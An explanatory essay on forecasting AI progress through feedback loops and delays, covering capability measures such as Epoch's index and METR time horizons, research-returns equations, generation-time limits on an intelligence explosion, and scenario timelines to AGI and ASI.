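# Feedback loops and delays in forecasting AI progress

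## Loops, delays and measures of AI progress

Most forecasters of AI progress start from the rate at which capability has risen and expect that rate to continue. Two developments have made this less safe than it used to be. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, and AI companies use revenue from their models to pay for the chips that train the next ones. In both cases a result of progress causes more progress, which is called a feedback loop. Progress also has effects that work against it, often months or years later. Easy discoveries run out, electricity runs short, and accidents or new data centres provoke opposition.

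Much of the vocabulary for such problems comes from system dynamics, a method that Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1950s. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky swung in a three-year cycle. The business cycle did not account for it. Forrester worked through the firm's hiring and layoff decisions by hand and found that the way the firm made them produced the swings.

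### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is an amount that accumulates, such as the chips a company has installed or the methods its researchers know. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, such as chips installed per month or methods discovered per year. A flow can change suddenly, but a stock takes time to grow or shrink. For example, a company that doubles its chip purchases today will have hardly more chips next week.

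Adjusting a shower's temperature involves a stabilising loop, a circle of causes in which an increase leads to something that holds it back. The bather feels cold water, turns the tap towards hot, and stops when the temperature is right. This works well with a short pipe, but suppose the water takes 20 seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. It starts at 22 degrees, the bather wants 38, and each notch of the tap adds 4 degrees, so four notches would be enough. The bather turns the tap one notch every five seconds for as long as the water feels too cold. The bather has already turned it four notches before any warmer water arrives, and the first of that water is only 26 degrees, so the bather keeps turning. By the time the water reaches 38 degrees, the tap is at seven notches, so the water keeps getting hotter and reaches 50 degrees 15 seconds later.

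The 20 seconds are a delay, the time between a cause and its effect. The scalding is an overshoot, which is growth beyond a sustainable level or rate because the correction comes late. The size of the overshoot depends on the length of the delay and on how hard the bather corrects. Turning up the heat one notch every 20 seconds would have brought the water to 38 degrees in 80 seconds without scalding the bather.

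A reinforcing loop is a circle of causes in which an increase leads to a further increase. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Ord (2026) gives the example of a microphone near a loudspeaker. The speaker plays what the microphone picks up, the microphone picks up the louder sound, and the volume climbs. Each trip round the loop takes a certain time, called the generation time. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. In AI, Ord puts the generation time at seconds for a system that redesigns the software around itself, months for a better way of training models, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

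### Elasticity and the strength of a loop

Whether a reinforcing loop matters depends on how much of an improvement feeds back into further improvement. Economists measure each link with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of research output to the number of researchers is 0.5, then 10% more researchers produce roughly 5% more research, and doubling the output takes four times as many researchers.

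Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define the strength of a loop as the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1% larger stock of known methods makes AI systems 0.5% more capable, and systems that are 1% more capable speed up the discovery of new methods by 1.6%. The loop strength is then 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so a 1% larger stock of methods speeds up the discovery of new ones by 0.8%.

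A loop with a strength between 0 and 1 raises the number of discoveries per year but lowers the percentage growth rate. Suppose a laboratory knows 100 methods and finds 10 new ones a year, a growth rate of 10%. With a loop strength of 0.8, it will find about 17 a year by the time it knows 200, and growth will have fallen to less than 9%. With a strength of exactly 1, it would find 20 and growth would stay at 10%. With a strength of 1.2, it would find 23 and growth would rise to 11.5%. This assumes that the elasticities stay the same while the stock doubles, which may not be true in practice. When several loops run through the same stock, their strengths add up, so two loops that are each too weak to speed up growth can do so together.

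Recursive self-improvement means that AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, with or without human participation. Ord uses the term this broadly, while some writers reserve it for full automation. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition. It means that progress keeps getting faster even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In the laboratory with a loop strength of 0.8, AI helps to improve AI, but the growth rate still falls.

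### The inputs and the loops that connect them

To build better models, AI companies need researchers and engineers, data, algorithms, training compute and experimental compute. Algorithms are the methods that turn computing power and data into a working model. Training compute is the computing power used to produce a model, while experimental compute is used for research trials and can be much larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

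Researchers express progress in algorithms as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method gets the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues use one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

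The loop that attracts the most attention runs through these algorithms. Better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same compute. Researchers then use that model to write code, run trials and propose ideas, which leads to better algorithms. This loop needs no new factories or customers, so it could in principle run quickly. It slows mainly because ideas tend to get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Progress itself causes this slowdown, so the effect is a stabilising loop, like the bather's hand on the tap. Progress also slows if AI speeds up only some of the work and researchers have to wait for human judgement or for available chips to run experiments on.

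In another loop, more capable models bring in more revenue and investment, which companies spend on chips and data to build still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen within one company long before AI visibly affects a national economy, and they think it is clearly happening already. But companies need time to order chips, build data centres and connect them to a power supply. Shortages of electricity or capital can also slow the loop, as can residents who object to a data centre or governments that restrict a model's release. Such objections are often a response to growth, and they tend to come late.

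The two loops are connected because chips bought with revenue are also used for research. A better algorithm can therefore raise capability directly, and again through the revenue it generates.

### Two measures of capability

All of this requires a numerical measure of AI capability. Individual benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) work only for a while, because once all strong models do well on a benchmark, their scores are too similar to show which is better. According to the research institute Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years.

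The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI can infer which benchmarks are harder when the same models have been tested on several of them, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the hard ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores about 154 in Epoch AI's data. These scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. The index can also show changes in pace, such as the near-doubling of its growth rate that Epoch AI dates to April 2024.

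Because the index is built from benchmark scores, it overstates what a model can do when developers tune the model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune for benchmarks more aggressively.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in a more tangible unit, the time a task takes skilled humans. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a range of tasks and then had AI models attempt the same ones. They estimated how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since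 2019.

This number is easy to misread. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so it does not measure how long a model can work on its own. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so 50% is not the model's chance of success on every task. METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the horizon for messier work may be far shorter.

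The most pressing weakness in 2026 is that METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in its February progress report it described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's page had no further updates by 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Estimates below 16 hours also have wide margins of error. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

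### Why the choice of scale matters

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends at least as much on the measure as on the technology. In chess, for example, players and programs have Elo ratings, and a difference in rating translates into odds of winning. Leaving draws aside, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, and a lead of 1,200 means 1,000 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against an opponent who never improves grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each decade. For this reason, Ord objects to papers which claim that chess programs, unlike AI in other fields, improve only linearly. He doubts that either description is the right one.

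The two measures of AI capability are related in much the same way. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points appeared to correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, a steady gain of 10 points a year would quadruple the time horizon every year, so the time horizon would grow exponentially while the index grew linearly.

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. A machine that goes from failing once in 10 runs to once in 1,000 has improved a hundredfold by that measure, while its success rate has risen only from 90% to 99.9%. If it never failed, the time between failures would be infinite and the success rate would be 100%. An infinite time horizon would likewise mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's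 collection. A model could achieve that and still be poor at learning from few examples, or at anything else the tasks don't test.

The size of a single link depends on the scale used to measure capability, but the strength of the whole loop does not, provided both links use the same scale. In the earlier example, methods raised capability with an elasticity of 0.5, and capability raised discoveries with an elasticity of 1.6, which gives a loop strength of 0.8. Squaring all the capability scores changes the elasticities to 1.0 and 0.8, but their product is still 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues note the same property in their own model.

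### Trend lines and loop models

Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that the causes behind it will continue as before. The causes of the seven-month doubling of the time horizon were themselves growing fast, though the chart doesn't show them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If companies can no longer pay for such growth, the time horizon should grow more slowly, and if AI takes over more of the research, it may grow faster.

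Either would be hard to foresee from past data. METR fits an exponential to its measurements because it matched models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It does not fit an S-curve, which rises and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. Another reason is that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

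A forecaster who builds a loop model tries to work out when the causes will strengthen or fade, instead of assuming they will stay constant. This requires the elasticities, the delays, and some idea of how both will change, all of which are hard to obtain. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that they have "almost no evidence" on how much a more capable AI system adds to research effort, a link on which the whole research loop depends.

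## How AI that helps build AI speeds up its own improvement

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord points out that the argument requires each new machine to design a better one in turn.

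Good left out the difficulty of each further step. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the designers' ability to find them, each step takes longer than the last. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues reject the idea that fully automating AI research is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example in which progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps doubling. Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next halving takes six papers, because the easy ideas are gone, and two researchers need three months to write them. The one after that takes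 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months.

Suppose instead that each halving takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before: two, then three, then four and a half. The researchers finish these in 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Each period is three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the workforce.

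### Jones's research equation

Researchers who model AI progress often borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work and coordination problems, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which economists call "fishing out". If β = 0.5 and the level of technology has doubled, the same researchers add about 41% more technology per year than before. But because the level is twice as high, the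 growth rate is about 29% lower.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore always slows. If β = 0.5, each doubling of technology takes 41% longer than the one before. Jones suggested that technology still grew exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which increased the number of researchers. That feedback loop is slow because people take decades to raise and train.

### When AI does the research

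With AI, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains, better software can enlarge the research workforce directly. In the simplest model, AI does all the research and becomes cheaper to run but no smarter. The amount of research labour is then

L = C · A

where C is the computing power available for research and A is how efficiently AI researchers run on it. This is a slightly different use of A, since algorithmic efficiency normally refers to the compute needed to train a model and not to run it. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at roughly similar rates.

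Substituting C · A for L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the path of growth depends on the total loop strength, 1+λ−β. In this exponent, 1−β is the direct effect of existing methods on the search for new ones, and λ is the feedback through AI labour. The growth rate falls if λ is smaller than β, stays constant if they are equal, giving exponential growth, and rises if λ is larger.

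In the cases below, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop strength (1+λ−β) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | about 7% shorter | the same | about 15% longer |
| Doublings after 1 year | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Doublings after 5 years | 16 | 10 | 6.6 |
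| Doublings after about 90 months | infinite | 15 | 8.5 |

With β = 0.5, the first ten doublings of efficiency take about 45 months, and a doubling then takes three months. The next ten are complete by about month 67, when a doubling takes six weeks. All the remaining doublings occur before month 90, when efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

With β = 0.8, the tenth doubling alone takes about 21 months. AI labour still helps a great deal, because each doubling would take 74% longer than the last with a fixed human workforce.

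After five years, efficiency has risen about 65,000-fold in the accelerating case and about 95-fold in the fading one. After one year, the two cases are almost the same. Measurements of real progress are too imprecise to show such a small difference. For example, Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

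### What the model leaves out

A model in which efficiency grows to infinity could still describe most of the rise correctly if the actual upper limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Growth has to slow as it approaches that limit. Using the model therefore doesn't require believing in infinite efficiency, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does.

The prediction that acceleration ends in a blow-up also depends on the form of the equation. In Jones's equation, research speed depends on a power of A, and any power above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time. Ord gives the counterexample dA/dt = A log(A). Each doubling of A still takes less time than the last, but the doubling times don't shrink fast enough for A to reach infinity in finite time. The number of doublings so far itself doubles at regular intervals, so A grows faster than any exponential.

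The model also omits any improvement in the AI researchers' intelligence. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was the better use of their time. The model can't be used to estimate how fast they would then progress.

Full automation would also cause a one-off jump in speed, which is easy to confuse with acceleration. According to Eth and Davidson, the computing power needed to train a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They guess that the extra labour might cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. With λ = 0.6, going from six months to one would take about 20 times as much research labour. Whether progress keeps speeding up after the jump depends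 on the feedback loop.

Even a feedback loop that is slowing down could produce unusually large software gains within a year. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling of AI software takes a month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Five doublings would take about 300 days and improve the software roughly 30-fold. They say this is very roughly how much leading AI systems now improve in a year, but part of the current improvement comes from more and better chips. In the slowing case, the gain would come from software alone, at a time when AI could already do all AI research.

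### Two numbers called r

Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both numbers are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either one leads to the same conclusion about whether progress accelerates.

The two definitions of r otherwise almost always give different values. In the table, the accelerating case has an r of 1.1 by Ord's definition and 1.2 by Eth and Davidson's, while the fading case has 0.8 and 0.75. The gap grows as r moves away from the threshold. If λ is 1 and β is a third, Eth and Davidson's r is 3 and Ord's is about 1.7, and each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. Putting 3 into Ord's equation by mistake would give 25% instead.

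The ratio λ/β is enough to tell whether progress would accelerate, but predicting a date also requires the value of λ. Halving both exponents in the accelerating case, to λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, leaves the ratio at 1.2 but delays the blow-up from about 90 months to about 176, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

### Estimating the returns from past research

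The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it from historical data. If research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Eth and Davidson therefore compare the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort.

Their main evidence is an Epoch AI analysis of computer vision. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of image recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field to measure effort and estimated returns of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem.

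Eth and Davidson add a much rougher figure of 4 for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient per year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. They warn readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate.

Eth and Davidson arrive at their own range largely by judgement. Figures for training efficiency leave out improvements that developers make after training, such as fine-tuning a model for particular tasks, and they think these could as much as double the returns. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency gains might do the same. They settle on 1 to 4, then reduce this to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of computing power for their experiments, whereas this loop has to run on a fixed amount.

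A range from half to twice the threshold gives little reason to favour either outcome. Eth and Davidson still think acceleration is "at least decently likely" without social barriers. They expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power, such as learning more from small experiments. The historical estimates don't include these workarounds, so the argument for acceleration depends partly on a prediction about what AI researchers will be able to do.

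The historical estimates have other weaknesses. The average quality of researchers may have changed as their field grew, which a headcount would not show. The computer vision data measure the computing power needed to train a system, while the simple loop depends on the computing power needed to run one. Growth in computing power also let researchers try methods that work only at a larger scale, which made new discoveries easier to find. On fixed hardware, these easy discoveries would run out, and returns might fall faster than in the past.

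Returns must fall eventually, since there is presumably a physical limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this limit to be just above human ability, but nobody knows where it is. They also acknowledge that their basic assumption, that each doubling of effort brings a fixed number of doublings in software, could be wrong, and that this could overturn their analysis. Much of the support for the assumption comes from other technologies, such as transistors and solar panels.

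Returns above 1 are not unusual. Davidson earlier estimated returns of about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though both estimates may be somewhat too high. High returns lead to acceleration only if the technology also does the research. Better chips contributed little to the labour of designing chips, so chip performance did not improve at an ever-faster rate.

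### Millions of researchers at once

Even a precise estimate of past returns might not apply to a workforce of AI systems. Jones's equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

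AI research has the same problem. Parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts to finish, and more chips allow more runs at once without making each run shorter. A million AI researchers are also useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from one another's results. Trammell therefore proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the number of researchers or the ability to divide up and combine their work. He calls this ability parallelization technology, an example of which is software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

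If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual threshold still applies. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

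Low historical estimates of returns are therefore more informative than high ones. Returns below 1 rule out a blow-up on fixed inputs in both Trammell's model and the simpler one, but returns above 1 guarantee a blow-up only in the simpler one. Past data may be of little use for estimating the effects of parallelization, since Trammell thinks a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit.

AI workers could also be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy of a model starts with the same knowledge as the others, and copies can share code and experiment logs without onboarding. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but as the workforce keeps growing, adding workers could again stop helping. He suggests testing where this happens by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

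### Several linked loops

AI can speed up research on chips as well as software, and better chips also speed up software research. When feedback loops run through a single stock, their strengths add up, but these loops involve two stocks that grow at different rates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for such networks of loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

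The rule starts with a table of the elasticities within and between the fields. Suppose they are:

| Effect of a 1% higher level of | on software progress | on chip progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Chips | 0.3% | 0.5% |

On its own, each field's growth rate would fall, because a 1% rise in its level speeds up its progress by less than 1% (0.8% for software and 0.5% for chips). But if the level of software rises by 1% and that of chips by 0.76%, software progress speeds up by 1.03% (0.8% from software and 0.23% from chips) and chip progress by 0.78% (0.4% from software and 0.38% from chips). In both fields, progress speeds up by a larger percentage than the level rises, so both growth rates increase.

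Mathematicians call this table a matrix. Such a balanced increase comes back multiplied by the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, here about 1.03, and growth accelerates when this number is above 1. For two fields that would each fade alone, a shortcut is to compare the product of the two cross-effects (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12) with the product of the amounts by which the fields fall short of 1 (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). Growth accelerates only if the first product is larger. If chips raised software progress by only 0.2%, the first product would be 0.08 and the whole system would fade.

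The same rule can include money, because higher economic output pays for more research. Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Because the six-year figure depends on full automation of software research, it gives little indication of when an explosion might happen in the real world.

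### Narrow and broad acceleration

All these models represent AI capability as one thing. Cunningham and colleagues divide it into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. An AI system could therefore find better training methods at an accelerating rate without improving nearly as quickly at most other work.

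One reason to expect such a split is that AI systems tend to progress faster on tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as making a program run faster or proving a theorem. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Other kinds of work may depend on scarce data, and better algorithms may not make up for the shortage.

Whether accelerating algorithmic efficiency also accelerates broad capabilities depends on how much each 1% gain in efficiency adds to them. With a loop strength of 1.1, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 7% each time efficiency doubles. If the effect of each 1% gain on broad capabilities shrinks by about 7% over the same doubling, broad capabilities grow at a constant rate. If the effect shrinks faster, their growth slows even though efficiency is still accelerating.

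Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the effect of efficiency on capability has stayed about the same so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a near-constant amount each time training compute grew by a given factor, and they assume that better algorithms act like extra compute. However, the effect could be weakening in work that is harder to score, even if it is steady on benchmarks.

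Cunningham and colleagues admit that the boundary between narrow and broad acceleration is also less clear than in the model. A system that improves algorithms to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. They still consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad in the near term, though they estimate that the loop is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. If narrow acceleration came first, it would appear in the efficiency of algorithms, possibly long before it appeared in economic statistics.

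## How the length of each cycle limits acceleration

In the equations behind most models of an intelligence explosion, every improvement speeds up research immediately. But a laboratory must first build the improvement into a new system, then test and deploy that system. Ord argues that the time this takes, the generation time, determines whether growth can reach infinity, and that smooth equations obscure this.

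Suppose a system's capability starts at 1 and rises at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If every gain feeds back immediately, capability reaches infinity after one year. Suppose instead that gains feed back only once a year, when a new system replaces the old one. After one year capability is 1 + 1² = 2. After two years it is 2 + 2² = 6, then 42, then 1,806, and after five years about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date, because only finitely many cycles have ended and each added a finite amount. Capability stays finite however steeply the gains rise, even if cycles get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length.

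To reach infinity by a certain date, which mathematicians call a singularity, a loop has to complete infinitely many cycles before then. Ord proves that this requires two things:

- The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year have no finite total, because they shrink too slowly.
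- The gains from all the cycles add up to more than any finite number. They don't have to grow. A constant gain per cycle is enough, and so are gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each cycle multiplies capability A by 2^A, but the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year, so there is never a singularity. A singularity does occur in another example, where the nth cycle adds only 1/n to capability but takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year.

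The same examples show that a singularity has little to do with progress in the next few years. If capability starts at 1 in the first example, it grows to a 620-digit number in just over two years. In the second, it rises by about 2 in that time, and the singularity comes after about a century. Ord's theorem undermines the practice of predicting the date of the explosion from a smooth equation. For example, the simple research model with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 reaches infinity after about 90 months, but only if the length of the cycles shrinks towards zero by then.

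Doubling time can fall even if cycles stay the same length. In the example with yearly cycles, capability doubles almost 11 times during the fifth year, or about once every 34 days. Measurements over a limited period also cannot show whether a singularity lies ahead, because growth could speed up or slow down later.

### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion driven by shrinking cycles. As Ord retells it, computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, a version of Moore's law. Solomonoff imagined that AI researchers running on those computers took over the work of making them faster. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. Infinitely many doublings fit within four years, so speed becomes infinite at the end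 of year four.

But new chips take time to make, however fast their designers think. Suppose no cycle can take less than three months:

| Years since the start | Doublings with no minimum | Doublings with a three-month minimum | Increase in speed with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4-fold |
| 3.75 | 4 | 4 | 16-fold |
| 4 | infinite | 5 | 32-fold |
| 5 | – | 9 | 512-fold |
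| 6 | – | 13 | 8,192-fold |

The two versions are identical for the first three and three-quarter years, so nobody could use the record of progress over that period to tell them apart. After that, the version with a minimum grows exponentially at 16-fold a year. A minimum of one month would allow 4,096-fold a year, so the growth rate depends heavily on how short a cycle can get.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity doesn't require computers to double in speed each generation. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the cycles take 2 years, 6 months, about 2.7 months and so on, and they add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the hundredth generation is ready after about 10 years and the thousandth after about 15, but the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

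Ord treats these as instructive toy models. Moore's law has required more and more labour and capital, and Solomonoff's version leaves both out.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it within seconds, but this improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. If the model itself stays the same, the agent will probably soon run out of useful changes to make.

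He therefore thinks it plausible that AI progress will go through several phases. In this scenario, human researchers at first improve AI at a steady percentage rate. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the cycles, so the growth rate rises. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate set by the speed of machines. Eventually the room for improvement runs out and capability levels off.

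Growth in the machine-speed phase is exponential only if each cycle improves capability by the same percentage. If each cycle instead added the same absolute amount, capability would grow linearly. If the percentage kept rising, for example from 10% in one month to 20% and then 30%, growth would keep accelerating even if the cycles stayed the same length. A minimum cycle length rules out a singularity, but doesn't by itself stop acceleration.

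The plateau could also come well below the limits of intelligence. Ord mentions three possible causes: the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and training data that contain little information about some kinds of work. But he also warns that research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. A constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-speed progress every year.

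### How fast a lead can grow

Ord's theorem concerns infinity, which nobody expects to reach. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Burtsev (2026) of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, gives a more usable result, a limit on how fast the research loop can amplify an improvement. Its model assumes that a gain in capability speeds up research only after a fixed delay, τ (tau), which is the time it takes to develop the gain into a working successor.

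Imagine two otherwise identical laboratories, one of which starts with AI that is 1% more efficient at research tasks. Three quantities determine whether its lead grows:

- a is the gain, or how much better AI could speed up research if nothing got in the way. If a is 3, the leading laboratory could work 3% faster.
- χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that survives the development pipeline. Some AI-generated results fail their checks, wait for computing power or never make it into the next model. If half the gain survives, the laboratory works only 1.5% faster.
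- σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If σ is 1, the leading laboratory faces problems that slow it down by 1%.

Burtsev combines them into a single ratio:

R = χa/σ

In the example, R is 3 × 0.5 / 1 = 1.5. The lead grows from cycle to cycle when R is above 1, because the extra speed outweighs the extra difficulty, and shrinks when R is below 1. In the simple model where AI does all the research and nothing is lost in the pipeline, a equals λ and σ equals β, so R equals λ/β, the returns to research effort.

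According to Burtsev, a laboratory can have a high χ even with people heavily involved, provided they check and integrate the AI's work efficiently. A highly automated laboratory can have a low χ if much of its systems' output is unusable.

The delay has no effect on whether R is above 1, but it affects how fast the lead grows. If v is the current pace of progress, the lead's growth rate s satisfies

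s/(vσ) + 1 = R e^(−sτ)

Faster research makes the first term smaller. As this term approaches zero, s approaches ln R / τ, so the lead grows by at most a factor of R during each delay. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the limit is 0.81 per year, at which the lead doubles in about 10 months. With a delay of three months, the lead would double in about 5 months.

Adding chips and researchers helps a lot when research is slow, but much less when it is near the limit. Suppose progress makes research harder at a rate of 10% a year. With the same R and half-year delay, the lead takes about 15 years to double. If research becomes ten times as fast, doubling takes a little over two years, and at a hundred times the original pace it takes about one year. Beyond that, speeding up research hardly helps unless the delay gets shorter. In practice, extra researchers may stop helping sooner,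 because of the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes.

### Burtsev's scenarios

The limit applies when the lead is small and R is constant. Burtsev expects χ to rise over time as AI takes on more of the pipeline, and research to get harder as easy improvements run out. R may therefore rise above 1 for a while and later fall below it again.

He simulates this on a scale where today's capability is 0 and the most that current methods can achieve is 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning broad competence across important tasks, at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much higher performance on those tasks, at 0.8. In every scenario, the delay is half a year and χ rises from 0.5 towards 1. Only the gain a differs. The highest value of R follows from his formula.

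| Scenario | Gain a | Highest R | Years from 2026 to AGI | Years from 2026 to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

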